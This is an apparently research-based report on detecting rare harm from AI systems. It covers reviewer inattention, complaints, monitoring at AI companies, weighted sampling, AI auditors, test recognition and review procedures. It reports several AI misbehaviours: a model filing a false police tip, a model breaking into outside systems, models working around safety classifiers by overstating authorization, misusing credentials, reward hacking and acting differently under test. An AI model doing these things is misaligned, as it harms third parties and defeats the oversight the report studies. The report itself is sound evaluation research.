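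Developers describe similar habits in their daily work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, and in general the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. These shortcuts are sensible when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. They are riskier when mistakes are serious or hard to reverse, because a reviewer who relies on the tests will miss whatever the tests miss.

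### When an AI has already given its verdict

Reviewers sometimes see an automated rating next to the work they are judging. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how such a rating affects experts. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

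A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had suggested the mark and 1.6 when they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to the average error. In the lenient version, they were off by about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

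Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect in the harsh version mainly to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability. That explanation is uncertain because the researchers asked about ability after the teachers had given their marks, and because teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

The AI label matters little for choosing between A and B, since it applies to both. The influence of the suggested mark matters more. On average, teachers' marks were far from the fair mark, even though the list made it easy to work out. They were further off in the lenient version, whoever they thought had suggested the mark, though some of that may be reluctance to give any student a 2. An automated monitor also makes a lenient error when it rates a harmful output as acceptable.

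Every exercise came with a wrong mark, and each teacher judged only one exercise. The experiment therefore measures how much experts defer to a mark they are given, but not whether they would stay alert through a long series of correct marks.

### Failures that users don't report

A developer could also compare policies by counting complaints from users, who see far more outputs than any reviewer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They used AI models to label whether each conversation contained a failure and whether the user showed any sign of noticing. The models labeled 62,557 conversations as containing failures. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed. Often the user left, or the assistant gave a plausible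 answer to a different question from the one the user meant.

The 79% may include problems that users noticed but didn't mention. In 63% of all the conversations the user wrote only one message, and someone who gets a bad answer can leave without saying so. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The labels are also uncertain. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the conversations in a test sample, which shows that they applied similar standards, but those standards could be wrong.

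Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop in the failure rate is more informative than the share of failures that were invisible, because no user replied to the new answers and there was almost no way for a complaint to appear.

Complaints are an unreliable way to rank policies, even when there are many of them. The rate of justified complaints is the share of conversations that fail multiplied by the share of failures that users complain about. Suppose one assistant fails in 4% of conversations and users object to half of these failures, which gives a complaint rate of 2%. Another fails in 8%, but its mistakes are so convincing that users object to only 12% of them, which gives a rate of about 1%. The second assistant gets about half as many complaints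 even though it fails twice as often. The share of failures that users complain about also varies by subject. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failure was most strongly associated with software development, where users can often check whether an answer works.

Complaints have the advantage of scale. Over a million outputs, policy A does serious harm about 1,000 times and policy B about 10 times. If users reported 12% of these cases, the developer would receive about 120 reports on A and one on B, enough to tell the policies apart. But if users also complained about 1% of ordinary answers, the developer would have to find those 120 reports among some 10,000 others. Complaints also arrive only after the harm is done, and users won't report harm that they don't recognize or that doesn't affect them.

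### Why attention gets more expensive

Employers can pay people to check carefully, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, their argument assumes that modern AI tools fail rarely and unpredictably, so a reviewer can't tell in advance which outputs need attention. Checking all of them takes effort, and nearly all of that effort goes into work that was already correct. The argument also assumes that the employer can't directly see whether the reviewer is checking carefully, because otherwise it could pay for careful checking by the hour.

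If pay depends on results, a reviewer who approves everything unread will almost always be paid as if they had checked. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same mechanism in investment work, where better AI makes success more likely even when workers shirk, so employers must pay workers more to get them to put in effort.

A simple payment scheme illustrates the problem. Suppose checking an output costs the reviewer effort worth c, a share p of outputs is harmful, and a careful check always catches the harm. The employer pays b for each output that causes no trouble. A careful reviewer earns b − c per output, and one who approves everything unread earns (1 − p)b on average. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

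b − c ≥ (1 − p)b, which means b ≥ c/p.

If a minute's effort is worth $1, the employer must pay $1,000 per output to get reviewers to check policy A carefully and $100,000 per output for policy B. If each harmful output costs the company $1 million, checking B's outputs would prevent an average loss of $10 per output for $1 of effort, but no company would pay $100,000 per output to ensure that reviewers did it. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational company may delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

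The size of the effect depends on how the employer pays. If the employer instead paid $1,000 for each confirmed catch from policy A, it would pay once in 1,000 outputs, and the average cost would return to $1 per output. This requires someone to confirm each catch and a reviewer willing to work for weeks without pay. Professional pride and fear of blame also motivate people, though Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails.

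Their argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how closely real reviewers pay attention. Higher pay also doesn't give reviewers the knowledge they need to find a defect. In most of the tasks where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants overlooked a defect, they had done more than the required checks. More money might have persuaded them to spend longer, but it wouldn't have told them which requirement to test.

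### Who checks the agents inside AI companies?

AI companies use large numbers of agents for their own research and programming, and leave most of the checking to automated monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand. AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50. This implies that people read roughly one in every one to two million transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, the report estimates that monitors passed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 records of internal coding work to people.

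AI systems choose these transcripts because they look suspicious, which makes them much more useful for finding harm than 50 transcripts drawn at random. But reviewers can't judge from them how often the agents misbehave overall unless they know how much the monitors and filters miss.

Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers behind these monitors detect problems. Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures in real records of agents' work. But Anthropic has not extensively tested the later stages, in which AI summarizes the flagged transcripts and people read some of them, and OpenAI has not yet set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be. The reviewers' detection rate could matter a great deal. If the monitors flagged 90% of harmful transcripts and the filters passed on 90% of those, perfect reviewers would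 catch 81% of the harmful transcripts. Reviewers who noticed only 45% of what reached them, as the programmers did with silent defects, would catch 36%.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole process by planting flaws throughout agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They warn that the results would probably be too favorable, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

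They also want companies to report how long people take to respond. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A sudden rise in flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read, although a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

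### A false tip to the police

Some harmful acts are discovered only much later. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Anthropic itself had taken more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026).

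Two days after telling the police, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). The report describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact." That seems fair for this tip, since it never reached an investigator, but a more plausible tip might have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes.

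No user had asked for the tip, so none could complain about it, and the spam filter kept it from the people most likely to object. The transcript would probably have looked like a successful task, because the model was supposed to do things on webpages. To recognize the harm, a reviewer had to consider where the form went and whether the information was true.

The delay alone doesn't show that a reviewer missed anything, because nobody may have opened the transcript. That seems more likely than somebody reading it and seeing nothing wrong, given how few transcripts people read. If so, more careful reading wouldn't have helped.

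*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case in that set in August, seven months after it happened.

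Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases, all from evaluations built by a single outside partner, and no others as serious. Reading all 481 million transcripts at a minute each would have taken one person about 4,000 working years, and a random sample would almost certainly have contained none of the four cases.

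## How can samples be chosen so that rare harm appears in them?

Serious harm appears in a random sample only about as often as the policy produces it, which for policy A is once in 1,000 outputs. Evaluators can raise that rate by choosing which outputs reviewers see, but they can then estimate how common harm is only if they know how their selection skewed the sample and correct for it.

### Drawing more from risky situations

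Suppose, as in the example of the high-stakes clips, that 1% of the prompts policy A receives are risky, such as questions about drug doses. A does serious harm on a tenth of these and never on ordinary prompts. A reviewer who reads 100 random outputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing any harm. With enriched sampling, the evaluators instead draw 50 risky prompts and 50 ordinary ones, and the reviewer will see about five harmful outputs.

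Importance sampling recovers the true rate by giving each output a weight:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here hᵢ is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of its prompt in real use and in the sample. Risky prompts make up 1% of real use and 50% of the sample, so each risky prompt has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary prompt has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Five harmful outputs, all from risky prompts, give an estimate of 5 × 0.02/100, or 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who saw the same 100 outputs without the weights would estimate the rate at 5%, fifty times too high.

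If A never does harm on ordinary prompts, these 100 outputs give as precise an estimate of its overall harm rate as about 5,500 random ones. Suppose policy B does harm on one in 1,000 risky prompts, or one in 100,000 prompts overall. In a sample of 50 outputs on risky prompts from each policy, at least one harmful output would appear 99.5% of the time for A and 5% of the time for B. Comparing the two policies by random sampling takes about 8,100 outputs from each.

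The half-and-half sample puts A and B in the right order even without weights, but it might not do so for other policies. For example, a policy might handle every risky prompt safely but do harm on one in 200 ordinary prompts. In real use it would do harm about five times as often as A, but in the half-and-half sample it would show no harm 78% of the time, while A would show about five cases. Weights correct this only on average. They make harm on an ordinary prompt count 99 times as much as harm on a risky one, but most samples of this size would contain no harm on ordinary prompts from this policy.

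The best way to divide the sample depends on where the harm occurs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the estimate has the smallest random error when evaluators draw each situation in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its chance of failure. If A also did harm on one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, this rule would split the sample almost equally between risky and ordinary prompts, so reviewers would still read many outputs in which they expect to find no harm. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of prompt that the evaluators leave out altogether.

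A policy can also give a harmful answer to a prompt that it almost always handles well. Angell and colleagues make such answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, then collect answers from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling.

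In their estimates, one rephrasing of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small open model, from about one in a million to 19%. Evaluators who test only one wording of each dangerous request could therefore badly misjudge a policy. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognize harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a method that doesn't need the unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort to the half-written answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

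### Searching for a failure

Evaluators who only want to know whether a policy can do harm can look for the worst situations and stop at the first failure. They don't need to weight the samples.

Uesato and colleagues searched for rare failures in agents that controlled a simulated car or a simulated human body that had to stay standing. The typical body-controlling agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, or runs of the simulation. A 95% chance of seeing one fall would have required over 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's whole training. Instead, they trained a network to predict failures from records of earlier, less reliable versions of the same agent, then started the agent in the positions the network rated most dangerous. In the median case, this search needed 3,100 times fewer episodes than random sampling to find a fall, and 198 times fewer to find a car crash.

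With the simulated body, the researchers could find a single fall in about 33 episodes, but they needed about 15,000 to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. Random testing required 34 times as many episodes for the same estimate. Estimating the rate takes more episodes than finding one fall because the estimate has to cover every way of failing.

Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the body-controlling agent, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. This is strong evidence that choosing the sample well can improve a comparison between policies. However, the simulator detected every fall, so nobody had to recognize harm by reading. The method also depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same ways as its predecessors.

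People can also search for rare failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They paid contractors to write continuations with injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained it further on what the contractors found. After this training, the average time to find a new failure rose from 20 minutes to 44. For contractors using a tool that suggested changes of wording, it rose from 13 minutes to 26.

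The search revealed this improvement in robustness, but a very large random sample didn't. The researchers collected 100,033 story snippets without selecting for injuries and had people label them all. The classifier missed two of the 2,447 snippets that described an injury, both before and after the extra training. The search could also mislead, because someone who knew only that contractors could find a failure every 26 minutes might think the classifier was unreliable, even though it missed only about two injuries per 100,000 ordinary snippets. The result also depended on who was searching, since the researchers used the tool to construct more blatant failures than the contractors did.

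Finding a failure by searching proves that a policy can cause harm, but not how often it does. A thorough enough search would find harmful outputs from both policy A and policy B, even if A does a hundred times as much harm as B.

### What AI investigators add

AI models now do much of this searching. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic first released in 2025, an auditor model receives a short scenario description, plays the user and simulates the results of any actions the tested model takes. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes tests in which two auditors each run 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

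Developers use such audits to compare whole policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behavior.

These scores depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a behavior, a number the Petri 2.0 report calls "largely arbitrary," so they don't measure how often harm occurs in use. The report therefore recommends using them to compare models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) offers some support for this, since one of Petri's scores separated safe models almost perfectly from versions whose safeguards had been removed. But those models probably differ far more than two candidates for release would.

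The choice of scenarios can also determine which model looks worst. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether three coding models would exceed their instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused a colleague's credentials most often, GPT-5.6 Terra got around a file lock most often, and Kimi K3 most often took action when the user had only asked a question. The rates ranged from 1% to 94% and depended more on the scenario than on the model. To decide which model is safest, an evaluator also has to know how often each situation arises in real use and how much damage each action does, which an audit does not show.

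The information given to the auditor also affects how much harm appears in the samples. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured reward hacking, here cheating on impossible coding tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, one average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the tested model's behavior on a related benchmark, another rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the benchmark, without any records, produced most of that increase. Evaluators comparing two policies should therefore at least give the auditor the same material for both. Even this may not make the comparison fair, because the size of the effect varied between pairs of auditor and tested model.

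Researchers can measure what investigators miss by planting hidden behaviors in models for them to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained such behaviors into 56 language models and built an AI agent to uncover them. The agent's success varied greatly with the training method, and behaviors learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations. A detection rate measured on planted behaviors may therefore not apply to a flaw that arose in some other way.

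### Forecasting from the worst queries

Evaluators can learn something about rare harm even from queries that haven't yet produced any. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues starts by estimating each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behavior. It then converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, allows three patterns for the highest scores. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, called the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

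log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores to find a and b, then extend the line to rarer queries. The worst of n queries should have a score near the value of ψ at which S = 1/n, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts that score back into a probability.

Suppose the evaluators test 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, the query at the 99th percentile has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst query has one in 10,000. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by about 0.41. For 100,000 queries in use, the top score reaches −1.41, a probability of 1.7%. The evaluators would therefore forecast that the worst of these queries will produce harm about once in every 60 answers, even though no test query did so more than once in 10,000.

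Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a policy look safer than it is.

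Across all sample sizes, the forecasts missed by 1.7 powers of ten on average. Only 28% missed by more than a factor of ten, so those must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can tilt the line. A small test set may also contain no queries from the extreme range the line is meant to describe. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, far short of the billions that users send. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could estimate the probability of any harmful answer directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with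 Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes forecasting as best suited to anticipating when failures might appear at scale, and develops a different method for estimating the probability of a particular rare event.

One of their experiments suggests how well forecasts might rank policies. They used forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous queries within a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100. Policies A and B differ by that much, but many pairs of candidate policies will be closer in risk.

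### When an AI chooses what people read

AI triage, in which automated monitors read every output and pass a few suspicious ones to people, can find harm that a random sample would almost certainly miss. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, so a person reading 50 random completions would have had at most a 0.5% chance of seeing one.

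But a figure like this covers only the cases the monitor caught. Suppose policy A produces a million outputs, 1,000 of them seriously harmful, and the monitor flags 900 of those. People who read only the flagged outputs will miss the other 100, however carefully they read.

To estimate what the monitor misses, reviewers have to read a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag. If 3,000 of these are all harmless, then by the rule of three, there could still be up to almost 1,000 harmful outputs among the rest, in which case the monitor caught less than half of the harm. A sample of 30,000 would contain about three of the 100 missed cases on average, so reviewers could see what the monitor overlooks.

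Rare harm is difficult to capture in a sample when a filter works well. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier passed roughly 73,000 of the ordinary snippets, two of which described injuries. A random sample of 3,000 passed snippets would have had only about an 8% chance of including either. The researchers found both because the snippets were short enough for people to label the entire set.

Enriched sampling can also help with unflagged outputs. Most monitors assign a suspicion score, so evaluators can draw more of the outputs that were nearly flagged, then weight them to correct for the oversampling. This finds near misses with little review effort. It does little to find harmful outputs with very low scores, so part of the sample should still be random.

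Evaluators comparing two policies need a sample of unflagged behavior from each, because a monitor may catch one policy's failures more easily than the other's. For example, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, flags could drop after a switch to such a model either because it misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more of its misbehavior.

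### Behavior in tests and behavior in use

Weights correct for how often a situation occurs, but not for a policy that behaves differently when somebody is testing it. Suppose A does harm on 10% of risky prompts in real use but on only 2% when it recognizes a test. The weighted estimate will approach 1 in 5,000, not the true 1 in 1,000. Collecting more test outputs will only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong number. A policy that is better at recognizing tests could look safer than a policy that does less harm in real use.

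Current models can often recognize tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 2%, whereas a model that couldn't tell them apart would choose it about half the time. This measures what models can detect when asked. During an ordinary audit, they may not consider whether they are being tested, or they may suspect a test without mentioning it.

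The researchers then had the auditor revise its messages using the tested model's own advice on how to make them more realistic. The share of audits that passed as more realistic rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Opus 4.8. Scores for concerning behavior also rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5, so more realistic tests can change which policy looks safer. Sonnet 4.6 had often refused obviously harmful requests, but it went along more often when the harm was part of routine work.

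A model can score lower for misbehavior on a more realistic test without being safer. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and the models missed or ignored them.

Lim and Neo made audits more like real use by cutting 100 real coding sessions partway through and letting an auditor continue them. A judge model chose these continuations as more realistic than other real sessions 42% of the time, versus 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits invented from scratch. The tested model voiced some uncertainty about whether the situation was real in five of 900 continuations, and it never stated that it was in a test. But the auditor still steers each session towards a chosen temptation, so the results show what a model does in that situation,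 not how often users will put it there.

Models that believe they are being tested don't always behave better, as Claude's break-ins during supposed simulations showed. Evaluators can avoid the effects of that belief by sampling records of real use, but outsiders rarely have access to these records, and any harm found in them has already happened.

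## How can the reviewing be arranged so that rare harm is noticed and weighed?

A well-chosen sample helps only if reviewers notice the harm in it and give it enough weight. When harm is hard to spot, accepting the majority verdict of several reviewers can lead to more misses than relying on a single reviewer.

### When the majority is wrong

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous ones, called blasts, and harmless ones. The students knew in advance what share of the images were blasts. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts. The researchers then drew seven students' judgments of each image at random and took the majority view. When the share was 25% or 50%, the majority missed fewer blasts than individuals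 did. At 10% it missed more, and the miss rate rose as the number of votes went from one to seven.

To see why, suppose three people vote and each independently recognizes a blast with probability p. The majority is right if all three recognize it, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Subtracting the chance that a single person is right gives

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

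This is negative whenever p is below one half, so if people are usually wrong, voting makes them wrong more often. The table applies the same calculation to miss rates from several studies: radiologists in the clinic (30%), the students (51%), programmers faced with silent defects (55%) and phone-game players looking for ultra-rare items (73%).

| Each reader misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses | All seven miss |
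|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 0.02% |
| 51% | 52% | 52% | 0.9% |
| 55% | 57% | 61% | 1.5% |
| 73% | 82% | 91% | 11% |

Judging by the last column, a better rule is to investigate an output if any reader flags it. This produces more false alarms, which somebody has to check. If each of seven readers wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, up to 7% of those outputs will get at least one flag.

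Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, tested this rule with two readers. People without medical training looked for a tumor pasted into 20 of 1,000 mammograms. People working alone missed some tumors, but when two people read the images in separate rooms and either one's flag counted, the 12 pairs missed none, once they had corrected wrong keypresses. Pairs who sat together and agreed on an answer also did better than individuals. But the tumor always looked the same and was easy to recognize, and Kunar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with luggage X-rays in which a second reader helped only slightly.

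Results from clinics are encouraging too. AHRQ PSNet's *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (2018) summarizes an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms in which a second reader led to more detected cancers and fewer women called back for further images. Adding readers need not add false alarms if someone settles their disagreements. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that a third radiologist does this in the Australian state of Victoria.

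The table assumes that readers make independent mistakes. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, tested this by having 34 people search each display twice. People missed more targets both times than they would have if misses were random. The excess was 20 to 30% of what it would have been if they had always missed the same targets. A reviewer who misses 30% of harmful outputs would then still miss 13 to 15% after a second look, compared with 9% if the misses were independent.

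That is still a large improvement, but these targets were plainly visible. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss harder targets more consistently. In AI outputs, the harder targets are harms that take special knowledge to recognize. Seven reviewers who don't know that a deleted folder held the only backup will all approve the deletion, so the second reviewer should have different expertise from the first.

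### Feedback and stated probabilities

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants again looked for blasts. Two thirds of the images were the ones the researchers wanted labeled, and 20% of these were blasts. The other third had known answers, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for half of the participants and 50% for the other half. Within each half, some participants answered yes or no, and others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

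When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more of the other cells, so the two error rates were much closer together. The images to be labeled were equally hard in both cases. Across all the images participants saw, including the feedback images, the share of blasts rose only from 20% to 30%.

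Caruso and colleagues found that feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. This probably doesn't apply here, because balanced feedback doesn't keep confirming that "no" is the right answer.

The stated probabilities allowed a further correction. If p is a stated probability, the corrected probability f comes from

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β,

where β moves every judgment up or down and α spreads them out or pulls them together. The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers, first for each person and then for the averages of nine people's judgments. These are the results with 20% blasts in the feedback, counting any probability above one half as a "yes."

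| Label | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no or stated probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, averaged and corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person separately led to more misses. Someone who is unsure whether a cell is a blast, and knows that blasts are uncommon, should usually give a probability below one half, and the average of nine such judgments is also low. In one set of averaged labels, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction moved many of these above one half. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities also gave far fewer misses than combining yes-or-no answers, so asking for probabilities helps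 even when there are no known answers to use for correction.

The researchers then trained image-recognition networks on the labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts in new images, a slightly lower rate than in the labels. Networks trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest, although the probabilities they gave were less accurate than those labels. An automated monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts could similarly learn to miss what the reviewers missed, and it would then repeat those misses across millions of outputs.

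Blasts were 200 times as common in this experiment as serious harm is in policy A's outputs, so reviewers of A would need planted examples to learn from. Evaluators would also have to adjust the corrected probabilities for how rare harm is. Suppose they fit the correction on a set in which half the outputs are harmful, and it gives one output a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In a stream where one output in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability just under 1%. A 50% cutoff would discard that output, although a 1% chance of losing 10,000 points justifies a second look.

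### Planting known targets

Many countries already require airports to use software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener they were fake (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The software is mainly meant to train and monitor screeners, but the planted images may also help them find real weapons.

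In a 2007 experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a weapon. The experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a weapon, and gave feedback during the bursts. The share of weapons people missed was then no higher in the 1,000 images than in the bursts. But they also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report weapons without getting better at recognizing them. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images, so the experiment needed many bursts.

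Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find a larger share of the other Ts and had no detectable effect on false alarms. Presenting the planted targets in bursts worked about equally well.

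The benefit doesn't extend to other kinds of target. When people had to look for both Ts and Os and every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind and 20% of the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common kind and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters that resembled the usual planted target, which may explain the difference.

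This limit is serious for AI outputs because reviewers who keep finding planted medical errors may get better at finding medical errors but no better at noticing a leaked password. Evaluators can plant many kinds of harm, but not the kinds they haven't thought of. Varied examples might make reviewers alert to harm in general. Becker and colleagues suggest a similar effect for weapons, but they didn't test it.

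Planting also works less well when harmful and harmless items look alike. Chen and Howe had people search for simulated tumors and added planted ones, raising prevalence from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read every image, at the same total workload. With realistic tumors, planting led people to find more of them, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and people were no better at telling tumors from background. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Planting might still be worthwhile for reviewing AI outputs, where a false alarm takes up an expert's time but a miss may be far worse.

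Planted outputs can distort comparisons between policies, because a reviewer who has just read a planted answer encouraging violence may remember it as something the policy did. Evaluators who plant harmful outputs should therefore compare policies using reviewers' judgments of individual outputs, with the planted ones removed, and not ask reviewers to judge the whole set at the end.

### Asking for the worst item

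Most attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010), people saw half of the items in each display before the other half, and they still missed many more targets when targets were rare. Becker and colleagues list other failures, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect* (Celani and Guevara Pinto, 2024) used a side task that drew attention to small details. People looked at more items, but rarity reduced detection as much as before. Splitting a long transcript in half or telling reviewers to slow down is therefore unlikely to be enough.

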